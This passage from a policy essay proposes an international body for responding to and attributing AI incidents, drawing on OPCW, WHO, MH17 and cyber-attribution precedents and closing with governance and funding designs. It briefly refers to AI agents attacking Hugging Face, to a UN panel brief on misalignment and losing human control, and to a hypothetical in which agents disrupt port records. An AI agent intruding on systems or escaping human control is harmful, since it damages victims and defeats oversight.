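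On 26 November, three Republican chairmen in the US Congress cited the finding when they asked Anthropic to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). In a disclosure form for the hearing, the company's witness, Graham (2025), called the campaign "CCP-sponsored" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). Yet Anthropic's report of September 2026 called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The change may only be loose wording, but a government considering sanctions would need to know which description the company stood by.

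"State-sponsored" is not a legal category. It could describe intelligence officers, contractors under orders or criminals who received some money, and the law treats these groups very differently. The criminals' conduct would probably not count as China's. Even if the hackers were intelligence officers, China might not have committed a wrongful act, because many lawyers think peacetime espionage does not in itself break international law.

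Anthropic could have published separate confidence levels for the operators' identity and for their link to the Chinese state, and said what kind of link it meant. It could have done this without exposing its methods, and China would have had a more specific claim to answer.

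## How a body could handle disputed attribution

China denied Anthropic's finding within a day, and the dispute went no further because no outside body had the authority to examine the evidence. Governments have used such bodies to investigate chemical attacks, the shooting down of an airliner and a pandemic, with mixed results. The table compares five designs for such a body by what happened when the accused denied responsibility.

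| Design | Example | After the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Leave attribution out | Most cyberattacks | Both sides repeated their positions |
| Find facts, name nobody | Salisbury poisoning; origins of COVID-19 | Allies had already sided with Britain; the COVID-19 question is still open |
| Attribution mandate | Two teams on Syria | Russia's veto ended one; the other carried on without Syria's help |
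| Independent experts | RAND's 2017 proposal | Untested, since nobody has set it up |
| Council or court | Aviation council on Flight MH17 | Russia appealed, which suspended the ruling |

### Leaving attribution out

If a body never names who was responsible for an incident, governments have no finding to dispute, so every member can keep working with it. The US-China channel that Karson and Koh propose would follow this design. But under this design governments still accuse each other, and no neutral party checks their accusations.

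This is roughly how governments handle cyberattacks now. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) cites a survey of 11 prominent suspected state operations between 2012 and 2017. In five, the victim's government never officially named a suspect. Governments have since become more willing to name one, often in groups. In December 2017 the United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world, and five allies joined in. But accusers seldom publish their evidence, and the American and British governments hold that the law does not require them to. Allies may accept such a finding on trust, but a country that distrusts Washington cannot check it, so North Korea lost little by denying responsibility.

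### Finding facts without naming anyone

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Eight days later Britain's prime minister told parliament that the poison was a type of nerve agent Russia had developed. Russia denied involvement and called on Britain to bring in the OPCW, which Britain did. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had used it.

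Shany and Schmitt conclude that Britain already had its own analysis of the poison and wanted the OPCW's credibility. Twenty of Britain's partners moved to expel Russian diplomats before the OPCW had finished, but its finding still made the identity of the poison much harder to dispute. An AI body could similarly confirm which model an attacker used, or which machines it ran on, and leave the rest of the attribution to governments.

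WHO's inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 had no mandate to blame anyone either, but the facts it was looking for could embarrass China. In early 2021, a team of 17 international experts spent four weeks in Wuhan and wrote a report with 17 Chinese counterparts. They graded four explanations, rating infection through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The international members had asked for raw data on 174 early patients but received only summaries. When the report came out, WHO's Director-General, Tedros, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory explanation needed more investigation. That July, China rejected WHO's plan for a second study.

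In June 2025, a new WHO expert group found that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. One member resigned, and three others asked WHO to remove their names from the report. American intelligence agencies have also reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

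China's refusal is weak evidence for any one explanation. A government might want to hide a laboratory accident, a badly regulated animal trade or how slowly its officials reacted. Leaving blame out of the mandate did not secure the data, because almost any answer would have reflected badly on China. A state would be in the same position if the missing evidence were its leading AI company's logs. The 2021 report also shows the risk of rating an explanation too early, since the team did not have enough access to justify calling one "extremely unlikely".

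### Naming the culprit in Syria

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators graded their evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming. By the end of October 2017 they had held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and the extremist group Islamic State for two.

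Syria denied using chemical weapons, and its ally Russia had a veto. On 24 October 2017, Russia blocked an extension of the mechanism's mandate, two days before the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia blocked two more attempts in November, and the mechanism closed. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited the town, which was dangerous to reach, and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft allegedly flew. These were real gaps in the evidence, but closing the mechanism did not fill them.

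Britain then took the issue to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It can also help any other member, on request, to identify who used chemical weapons on its territory. Russia argued that the convention gave the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame.

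The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019, according to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026). Its findings can be very specific. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020) quotes one that gives the aircraft type, brigade, airbase and bomb model in a sarin attack at about 6 a.m. on 30 March 2017. The team's coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, argued that such attacks needed orders from the military leadership, according to The Times of Israel's *Watchdog*.

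The team also attributes attacks by ruling out other suspects. Arab News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Daesh for 2015 Syria attack* reports that the team attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to Islamic State because no one else had "the means, motives, and capabilities". This method would rarely work for an attack that used an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable computers has the means.

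Syria and Russia opposed the OPCW's investigation team and accused rebels of staging attacks, according to Arab News' *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds*. The team worked for years without access to Syria, using witnesses, satellite images, and samples and munition fragments that others had collected. The OPCW's head office could not punish anyone. When the team's first report came out in 2020, the OPCW's Director-General said that further action was up to the organisation's members and the UN, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Regime Responsible for Chemical Attacks, Finds Watchdog*.

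Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 8 February 2025 a member of the team entered Syria for the first time, according to a progress report by the OPCW (2026). The new government cooperated with the team's report of January 2026, another first, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026). Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the government had submitted about 100,000 documents on the old weapons programme. OPCW staff have verified the destruction of 42 bombs that the old government never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

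SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that the team has now attributed to Assad's forces. It says that recovered bombs and chemicals strengthen the link between the programme and particular attacks. Findings that Damascus dismissed for years may therefore help in court, but they are not enough for a conviction. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that prosecutors should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence.

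The OPCW team is the best precedent for attribution against a state's will. Majority voting protected it from a veto, and it kept its evidence until somebody could use it. But it was very slow. Its January 2026 report dealt with an attack in October 2016.

The OPCW handled disagreement among its own staff less well. A chemical attack in Douma killed 43 people in April 2018. OPCW fact-finders concluded the following March that the attack had taken place, and the identification team later blamed the Syrian air force, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. By then, leaked documents had revealed that two inspectors disputed the fact-finding report. TRANSCEND's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article on a website hostile to the OPCW's findings, says the organisation also concealed the doubts of German experts it had consulted. The identification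 team examined rival explanations and rejected them, and the dissenters may well have been wrong. But readers learned of their objections from leaks, which gave Syria and Russia an argument. The OPCW could have prevented this by including the objections in its report with a reply.

### Independent experts

RAND's 2017 proposal, "Stateless Attribution", would keep governments out of the process. As Shany and Schmitt describe it, a consortium of private specialists would choose which cyber incidents to investigate and say who was responsible for each, how severe it was and how sophisticated the attackers were. Others would decide how to respond. No government could veto the consortium's investigations or order it to drop a case.

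The closest test so far came from a company, the American security firm Mandiant. In February 2013 it traced a long series of computer thefts to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai and published much of its technical evidence. China's defence ministry denied the accusation and said that internet addresses proved nothing. But other security firms could compare the evidence with their own records, so they did not have to rely on Mandiant's or the US government's word. Fifteen months later US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers.

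This is a good result for investigators with no official powers, although Mandiant sold its services to American clients and was not the neutral group RAND had in mind. Independent experts would find AI incidents harder to investigate because they cannot order anyone to keep or hand over logs. In the Hugging Face case, they might have described the attack in detail without learning that the agents were OpenAI's.

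### The ruling on Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where pro-Russian separatists were fighting the government, killing all 298 people on board. A Dutch-led safety inquiry under Annex 13 identified a Buk missile, and a criminal investigation by five countries traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. Russia denied any role and vetoed a UN tribunal in 2015. In 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men, two of them Russian, to life in prison. Russia refuses to extradite them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025).

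The Netherlands and Australia brought their dispute with Russia under the Chicago Convention because, according to The Independent, they could not go straight to the International Court of Justice, whose jurisdiction Russia does not recognise. The convention lets the 36-state Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) decide disputes about the treaty, and bars the parties to a dispute from voting. On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. ICAO says this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The two countries asked the Council to order Russia into talks on reparation, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025).

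In September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice "on all grounds" (AP, 2025). One of its arguments is that the Council had no authority over a shooting in an armed conflict, because the convention leaves states their "freedom of action" in war. The Council had reasoned that this freedom covers only force that complies with the UN Charter or operations that comply with the laws of war. Pezzano (2026) argues in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that an aggressor cannot use the exemption at all, but concedes that this would be difficult to apply to eastern Ukraine in 2014.

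Russia's other main argument is that the Council relied on evidence from investigations under "an interested party", the Netherlands, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025). As Foysal (2025) explains in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, the judges will have to decide how far to trust the investigators' reports, and Russia did not take part in the final phase of the Council's proceedings. Russia gave up its best chance to contest the evidence when it stayed away. Still, a neutral body should not leave most of the investigating to the state that later makes the claim.

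An appeal of this kind suspends the ruling, under the articles that ICAO reproduces. In November 2026 Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova described the ruling as frozen and said the appeal had reached the merits, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). More than twelve years after the crash, the ruling therefore has no legal effect on Russia, though it may have a political one. The Ukrainian agency UNN reported that Russia did not stand for a seat on the Council in November, after Ukraine, the United States and European countries took a joint position.

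Unlike an expert team, a council or court can make a legal finding that supports a claim for compensation. But it can do so only by applying a treaty, and AI has no equivalent of the rule against shooting at airliners. The process is also far too slow to calm a crisis.

### Why there is no such body for cyberattacks

Shany and Schmitt propose a multinational body that would identify the states or other groups behind cyber operations. It would be staffed by officials or private experts and modelled loosely on the OPCW's technical staff. Their proposal came out of workshops with officials, engineers and lawyers, which the Dutch foreign ministry helped to fund.

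They found that the states with the strongest cyber forces have little interest in an international attribution body. These states can investigate with their own spies and allies, and respond with their own sanctions and hacking tools. Some also prefer vague law because they think clear rules would restrain only the countries that obey them. Earlier proposals had other problems. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a council of states, which workshop participants thought was too ambitious and open to politics. Microsoft's 2016 proposal for a public-private body made people suspicious of the company's motives, and RAND's proposal gave states too little influence.

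Shany and Schmitt see three groups as more likely users. The first is states that are vulnerable to attack but lack good forensics and intelligence. The second is states that want allies to join them in condemning an attacker. The third is organisations such as the EU, which need evidence that will stand up in court because their own courts may review the sanctions they impose.

Powerful states may have more use for a body that investigates AI incidents than for one that investigates cyberattacks. Their intelligence agencies will not always be able to see a foreign developer's logs. American companies run many of the most capable agents, so other countries will often suspect the United States when they find an unknown agent in their networks. If the suspicion is wrong, a credible body could clear the United States, which the United States could not do for itself.

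Until such a body exists, governments themselves have to keep disputes from escalating. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (Kastelic, 2022), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggests 14 measures. An accuser should say how confident it is and rely on several sources, giving priority to technical forensics and using circumstantial evidence as support. It should talk to every state involved before it retaliates. States that an ally invites to join an accusation should examine the evidence for themselves. Kastelic also warns that governments can accuse the wrong state when politicians act before the investigation is complete.

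### A procedure for AI incidents

An AI body could combine the better parts of these designs in seven steps:

1. Contain first. The body sends the attackers' addresses to every affected state and to the accused, without mentioning blame.
2. Preserve evidence. Within a day, it asks the accuser, the accused and any company involved to keep their records.
3. Split the accusation. Investigators treat the model, the machines, the operator and the link to a state as separate claims.
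4. Hear the accused. The accused state sees the draft and all evidence that the body can share. It has 14 days to reply or suggest another explanation for investigators to test.
5. Publish graded confidence. Each claim gets its own grade, with the accused state's reply and any dissent by an investigator.
6. Record refusals. The report lists what each side withheld, including the accuser.
7. Leave sanctions to states. The body recommends no punishment.

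Three grades of confidence in an attribution would be enough: "high" for a probability above 90 per cent, "moderate" for one above 50 and up to 90 per cent, and "not established" for anything lower. The OPCW team uses one standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", as in the finding that EEAS's *Syria* (2026) summarises. Readers cannot tell from that phrase whether the evidence for one attack is stronger than for another.

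Publishing dissents is an old practice. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain came close to war. The two governments agreed to have five admirals establish who was responsible. Most of the admirals found the firing unjustified, and the report recorded the Russian member's dissent. The admirals also wrote that the finding did not discredit the Russian commander's military qualities or humanity. Russia paid compensation. A body investigating AI incidents may need similar tact when a state's agents attack by mistake.

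### State A and state B

Suppose AI agents scramble the cargo records at state A's two largest ports, halting work there for three days. A blames the military intelligence service of state B. B says that criminals did it with an open-weight model from a company in B. The case and all its numbers are invented.

A notifies the body within three hours. Some of the agents are running on rented servers in a third country, C, and take instructions from a control server in B. The body sends the servers' addresses to all three governments. C's cloud provider suspends the rented servers within two hours, but B takes almost three days to disconnect the control server. The body asks the ports and both hosting companies to preserve their data. The model's developer has no logs of the attack to preserve.

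During the next two weeks, investigators find a modified copy of the model on the disks in C. B hands over a police file on a criminal group but withholds the hosting company's customer records, citing national security. A says it has a recording of an officer in B giving the group orders, but won't let anyone hear it.

The investigators then have to decide what B's refusal is worth. Before it, they put the chance that B directed the group at 0.3. They think a guilty government would withhold such records 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 60 per cent, because governments generally dislike opening these files to foreigners. The updated chance is

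(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The refusal makes B look somewhat worse but does not settle the matter. After a month the body publishes these findings:

| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agents used the model from B | High | Modified copy on the disks in C |
| The control server was in B | High | Network records from A and C |
| The criminal group ran the agents | Moderate | Same payment account and malware as in earlier thefts |
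| B's government directed the group | Not established | No ransom demand; attack followed a trade dispute |
| B knew of the server and left it running for almost three days | High | The body's own message records |

One of the five investigators dissents, arguing that B's government probably gave the orders because criminals would have demanded a ransom. The report includes this dissent, B's reply and both refusals.

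A does not get the finding it wanted, but it can now complain that B failed to stop an attack from its territory, at least if both states accept that the duty to stop such attacks applies in cyberspace. This claim is much easier to prove, because the body's first notice is evidence of when B knew. B can say that investigators confirmed most of its account, but it will then struggle to explain why it does not prosecute the group.

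### Where the procedure still fails

Vetoes remain a problem even if the body answers to a majority of its members, because any permanent member of the Security Council could still veto UN sanctions. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks that the joint mechanism had attributed to Syria. Syria was a fairly weak state with a powerful ally. If the accused were the United States or China, it could also refuse access, withhold money or leave the body.

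Secret intelligence is harder to deal with. State A may be telling the truth about its recording, in which case the body's published finding would be too weak. The body could propose that two experts with security clearance, accepted by both states, listen to the recording and report only whether it supports the accusation. If A refuses, the body should disregard the recording, because intelligence that nobody else has checked can be wrong. Much of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons that the United States presented to the Security Council in February 2003 turned out to be wrong. The drawback of this rule is that a guilty state sometimes escapes blame because its accuser has to protect a spy.

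Findings also tend to arrive after governments have acted.

| Case | Early response by other states | Outside finding |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | American missile strike after 3 days | Joint mechanism blames Syria after nearly 7 months |
| Salisbury, 2018 | British expulsions after 10 days | OPCW confirms the poison after 39 days |
| Douma, 2018 | American, British and French strikes after 7 days | OPCW team blames Syria after almost 5 years |
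| MH17, 2014 | Wider EU sanctions after about 2 weeks | Aviation council blames Russia after almost 11 years |

The OPCW was much faster in Salisbury because Britain invited it and it only had to identify a chemical. An AI body could publish a short notice after 72 hours, covering only the model and the machines. A government that wanted to wait could point to the notice and the coming report when its public demanded a response. If its leaders had already decided to retaliate, the notice would probably not stop them.

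### One body or two

Having the same body respond to incidents and attribute them has practical advantages. Responders see the evidence first, and a separate team might arrive after someone has rebuilt the machines. Few people have the skills for either job, so two bodies would compete for the same staff. The OPCW has done both jobs under one Director-General, training Ukrainian responders and blaming the Syrian air force for chemical attacks.

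If the staff who help a government with an incident could later accuse it of causing one, the government may leave awkward admissions out of its notices. The same argument supports separating inspectors from accident staff at the IAEA. Attribution also makes enemies for the whole organisation. OPCW members used to take most decisions by consensus, but since the dispute over Syria they have often had to vote. An incident response body would need help from American and Chinese developers in many ordinary accidents, so it could not risk losing either country's cooperation over attribution.

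Separating response from attribution seems better than combining them, provided evidence can pass between the two bodies. The response body would contain the incident, preserve the records and establish technical facts. A separate panel would take up attribution only if an affected state asked for it, or if an accused state wanted to clear its name. The panel could use the preserved logs but could not treat a state's first notice as an admission. If the panel then lost its mandate in a dispute over one finding, as the joint mechanism did in 2017, the response body could continue its work.

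## Who would run the body and under what rules

The response body and the attribution panel would need members, staff and money. Governments could attach them to an existing institution or create a new one. Using an existing institution would save years, but the two bodies would inherit its members and voting rules, which may be poorly suited to AI incidents.

### The UN proposal of 2023

The United Nations once came close to planning such a body. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts to advise on AI governance. Their interim report that December listed seven functions for international institutions, and the sixth was to "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response". The experts suggested borrowing from the IAEA's reporting on nuclear safety and WHO's disease surveillance.

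By their final report of September 2024, the experts had dropped this as a separate function. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN, along with measures on standards, data and training. On incidents, they suggested only that governments use the dialogue to voluntarily share significant ones that had overstretched their agencies. They did not recommend an international agency, though they thought states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious.

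The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, drew delegations from more than 160 countries and ended on 7 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents started trying to get into Hugging Face. Governments often called for coordination, but according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), they said very little about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. Their shared theme was access to the technology. CADE, a civil society project, does not include incident reporting among the recurring themes it identifies in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The next session is in May 2027. A two-day annual meeting could not handle incident notices itself, but it could ask another body to do so.

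The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has done more. On 21 September 2026 it published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Its 40 members note that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a strong argument for pooling reports. But they relied on the companies' disclosures, the METR inquiry and other research, and the brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. They also offered options instead of recommendations, because the panel's mandate is strictly scientific, as its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes it. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel could not examine a case like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

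In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated the attack as a technical mystery and sidelined corporate liability. The objection is only partly fair, because the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". But it is a useful warning for an incident body, whose staff would need to examine the company's decisions as closely as the model's behaviour.

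The UN therefore has experts who monitor the risks of civilian AI. It has nobody to receive incident reports or coordinate an emergency.

### Five possible hosts

The ratings in this table are judgements, and most depend on how governments would set up the arrangement.

| Host | Membership | Speed | Technical skill | Access to companies | Trust among rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China arrangement | Two states | Minutes, if staff answer | High, through national agencies | Strong, through each state's own law | Low, but both rivals take part |
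| Network of AI institutes | About ten members, without China | Fast for technical questions | Highest | Good, but mostly voluntary | Low in Beijing |
| OECD or G7 | 38 or 7 states, without China | Slow for decisions | Good on definitions and data | Good, especially for the G7 | Low in Beijing and Moscow |
| UN office | 193 states | Slow for decisions, quick for relaying notices | Limited so far | Weak | Broad, though Washington is wary |
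| New treaty organisation | Whoever joins | Years to create, then possibly fast | Depends on hiring | Strong, if the treaty requires it | Depends on who designs it |

The US-China channel has no published terms yet. Its great advantage is that each government can order the developers in its own country to answer questions, and most of the leading companies are in one of the two countries.

The institutes' network began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, and they test models together. The Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a section on incident response and resilience. The Future Society notes that governments designed these institutes to give technical support, not to supervise. Companies voluntarily let the institutes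 examine new models and might stop if the same staff could demand logs after an accident. A test by the British institute caused an incident in July, so members would sometimes have to investigate themselves. The network would be an excellent source of experts but a poor choice to lead investigations.

The OECD already has an incident database and a reporting form. The G7 has no permanent staff, but it has AI companies' attention. Its leaders held a formal session with AI executives at Evian in June 2026, only the second such session with business in the group's history, according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026). The leaders' AI talks also covered incident sharing, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). China was not invited, Quartz (2026) noted. Even the allies disagreed about American restrictions on Anthropic's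 Mythos model, which President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted to make more widely available for cyber defence, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. If the G7 took on incident reports, it would probably pass the work to the OECD, which already collects companies' reports under the G7's voluntary code for AI developers.

The obvious home for the body at the UN is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the scientific panel's secretariat. The UN's permanent forum on cyber security may be more useful in an emergency, because it oversees the directory of national cyber contacts. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the forum's first substantive session, in July 2026. Delegates were discussing cyber threats on 21 July, the day OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face.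 The Security Council can also get companies to attend, and it heard from the heads of AI laboratories in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). But any permanent member can veto its decisions, including the United States, which has been unenthusiastic about a UN role in AI and was one of two states that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

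A new treaty organisation could have the powers it needs, but governments would have to agree on them first. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, five years after negotiators finished it. The Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization already exists, and China's foreign minister said in June that any country could join. Its founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, according to DWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?*. The United States would probably not send incident reports to it, just as China would probably not send them to the OECD.

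No existing institution would do the whole job well. The most practical design is probably a small new secretariat with its own governing council. The secretariat would use the UN's contact directory, the OECD's form and experts on loan from the institutes. It could start as a voluntary arrangement, perhaps building on Singapore's proposed pilot, while states negotiated binding duties.

### What experts have proposed

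The Future Society's London meeting in December 2025 was a closed session of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. Experts from 12 countries attended, including staff of the OECD, UNESCO, national AI institutes and leading developers. Most wanted common definitions and cross-border systems, because companies could otherwise choose the most lenient jurisdiction. Others argued that countries differ too much in capacity, politics and risk tolerance for a global standard to work.

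The Future Society lists recommendations that gained notable support, though not consensus. These would divide the work among existing institutions. International bodies would set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, and the institutes' network would help write compatible reporting standards. Middle powers and countries of the Global South would agree on positions before major meetings. This avoids a long negotiation, but it leaves nobody clearly in charge in an emergency.

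Chinese and European researchers made a much more ambitious proposal a month earlier. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) suggested a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would coordinate, set standards and have some oversight powers, and conventions could gradually bind its members. In an extreme emergency, countries would follow joint procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting the use of a model or freezing financial flows. These procedures are based on WHO's emergency procedure, though WHO can only recommend such steps to governments.

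The group's report of November 2026 is more cautious. The World Internet Conference now thinks it is practical to start by making existing rules and emergency procedures work together while different systems of governance coexist. It suggests specialist contact points, escalation criteria, response deadlines and joint exercises, and would test reporting and response procedures in controlled pilots. The UN would continue its dialogue and its work on training. This plan is less ambitious than a central platform, but more likely to give governments something they can use soon.

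### Votes and the right to start a response

Consensus reassures powerful states because nobody can outvote them, but it becomes harder to reach as membership grows. Suppose each of n members has a 2 per cent chance of blocking a decision, independently of the others. The decision then passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 per cent with 10 members, 45 per cent with 40 and 2 per cent with 190. These figures understate the chance of agreement because allies tend to object together. Still, a universal body that needed consensus for each incident would rarely act in time.

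Majority voting is faster, but the losing side may stop cooperating, as happened at the OPCW over Syria. The best way to reduce this risk is to vote on fewer things. Members could vote on the budget, the rules and the choice of director, while staff forwarded notices and arranged help without needing approval.

The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, has a voting rule that would be a useful compromise for the budget. When its council can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of the member countries and of donors who gave 60 per cent of the money. If an AI body divided its costs as the UN does, the United States would pay 22 per cent and China about 20, so they could block a budget together but not alone. That seems tolerable for budget decisions, provided the rule doesn't apply to individual incidents.

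If any affected state can start a response, some requests will be politically motivated. The director could turn down those that lacked basic facts. It is harder to decide whether staff should be able to act without a request. They would need to in a case like the Medicare breach, where the victim had noticed nothing. Governments might accept this if staff could only ask questions and pass on warnings.

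### Companies and money

An AI body can't work without the companies, which hold the logs and employ most of the experts. Some international bodies already give companies a formal role. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets companies join its technical groups as paying members, but only states vote on its treaties. The International Labour Organization goes further and gives employers and unions votes alongside governments.

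Giving AI companies votes would be a mistake, because a company could then help decide the budget of the people investigating it. Large developers should staff a contact point at all hours, sit on a technical committee and comment on drafts that concern them. This arrangement would still favour large companies over small ones and makers of open-weight models, who can rarely spare staff for committees. Some committee seats should therefore go to these two groups and to victims of incidents, such as Hugging Face.

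Companies may also want a way to learn from each other without exposing themselves to lawsuits. The Future Society suggests trusted intermediaries that collect reports from companies and governments and share them without names, as the information-sharing centres of some American industries do. This would work for near misses but not for a live intrusion, because the victim has to know whose agent it is dealing with.

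The body need not be expensive. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person covers perhaps 33 of them after leave and training. Three posts would therefore need 15 people. Adding 25 investigators and 20 other staff brings the total to 60, which would cost $12 million a year at $200,000 each. These are rough assumptions. For comparison, OpenAI was spending $12 million every 24 days on its search for past incidents.

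Relying on a few funders is a bigger worry than the size of the total budget. WHO had already cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth when the United States left in January 2026. Relying on voluntary donations would be worse, because a donor could stop paying while its own company was under investigation.

A levy on developers would provide steadier funding. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year already pay into international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. An AI treaty could charge companies that use more than a set amount of computing power. If 20 companies split $12 million equally, each would pay $600,000. The companies the body investigates would be funding it, so the treaty should fix the rate and let governments collect the levy.

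### States without a leading AI developer

Most countries have no leading AI company, but AI incidents can still harm them. Membership would give them early warnings, help with containment and a right to question governments that might otherwise ignore them. Many could not do the technical work alone. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, said in Geneva that countries of the Global South generally lack capacity for technical evaluation and safety audits, according to Xinhua.

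These countries also have something to offer in return. An attacker may rent servers in any of them, and investigators would then need that country's help to preserve evidence. The countries are also customers of AI developers. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes an expert meeting in Geneva that discussed a study of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. The study found common ground in areas including incident reporting, and speakers at the meeting stressed the power of countries on the "demand side". One small customer has little influence over a developer, but a developer would find it harder to refuse 50 customers that ask for the same notice in the same form.

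Members would need a contact point that always answers. Staffing one takes about five people, which is a lot for a small ministry, so neighbouring countries could share. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would set each country's duties according to its development and technical capacity. A speaker in a United Nations transcript similarly asked for minimum compatibility in incident reporting, phased in as each country's institutions allow.

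Lighter paperwork for poorer countries is reasonable, but every member should have to preserve evidence from the beginning. Otherwise, attackers would rent machines in the exempt countries.

Poorer members may also expect access to technology, since that was the common theme in Geneva. A response body could supply training, defensive tools and a tested open-weight model for reading logs, though it could not promise advanced chips. China already offers training and technology, and The Next Web (2026) argues that countries left out of the G7's plan for "trusted partners" may prefer China's offer. A body that offered only warnings might struggle to recruit these countries.

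### Two states or all of them

The case for starting with the United States and China is that a misunderstanding between them could do the most damage, and that they can agree on terms without waiting for other states. An agreement between two states can also lead to a large treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other states negotiated changes, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year later.

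Even supporters of the US-China track have modest expectations for it. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the value of a meeting between Xi and Trump lies in sustained dialogue and a shared understanding of bottom lines, not in immediate breakthroughs. The two governments could also write rules that suit themselves, such as an exemption from inspection for their own laboratories.

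The case for universal membership is largely practical. A channel between two states would not have helped Australia, and an agent can run on servers in a country outside any limited-membership group. Connecting every pair of the UN's 193 members directly would take 18,528 channels, whereas each country would need only one channel to a central office. The office could also keep passing on messages between rivals that had stopped speaking to each other.

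Universal agreements can be reached quickly. States adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA already existed and could run it. AI has no comparable organisation, so governments would have to build one while writing its rules.

Governments should pursue both approaches because they serve different purposes. The United States and China need their own line for the first minutes of a crisis, and they should not have to wait for 191 other countries before opening it. But they should design its message format so that other countries can use it, and forward any notice that concerns a third country to that country. Meanwhile, the wider body could begin with whichever states are willing, as long as any state can join on the same terms. Its founders should include some countries that both Washington and Beijing trust reasonably well, such as Singapore,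 and should not call it an alliance of democracies.

### Computer emergency teams as an alternative

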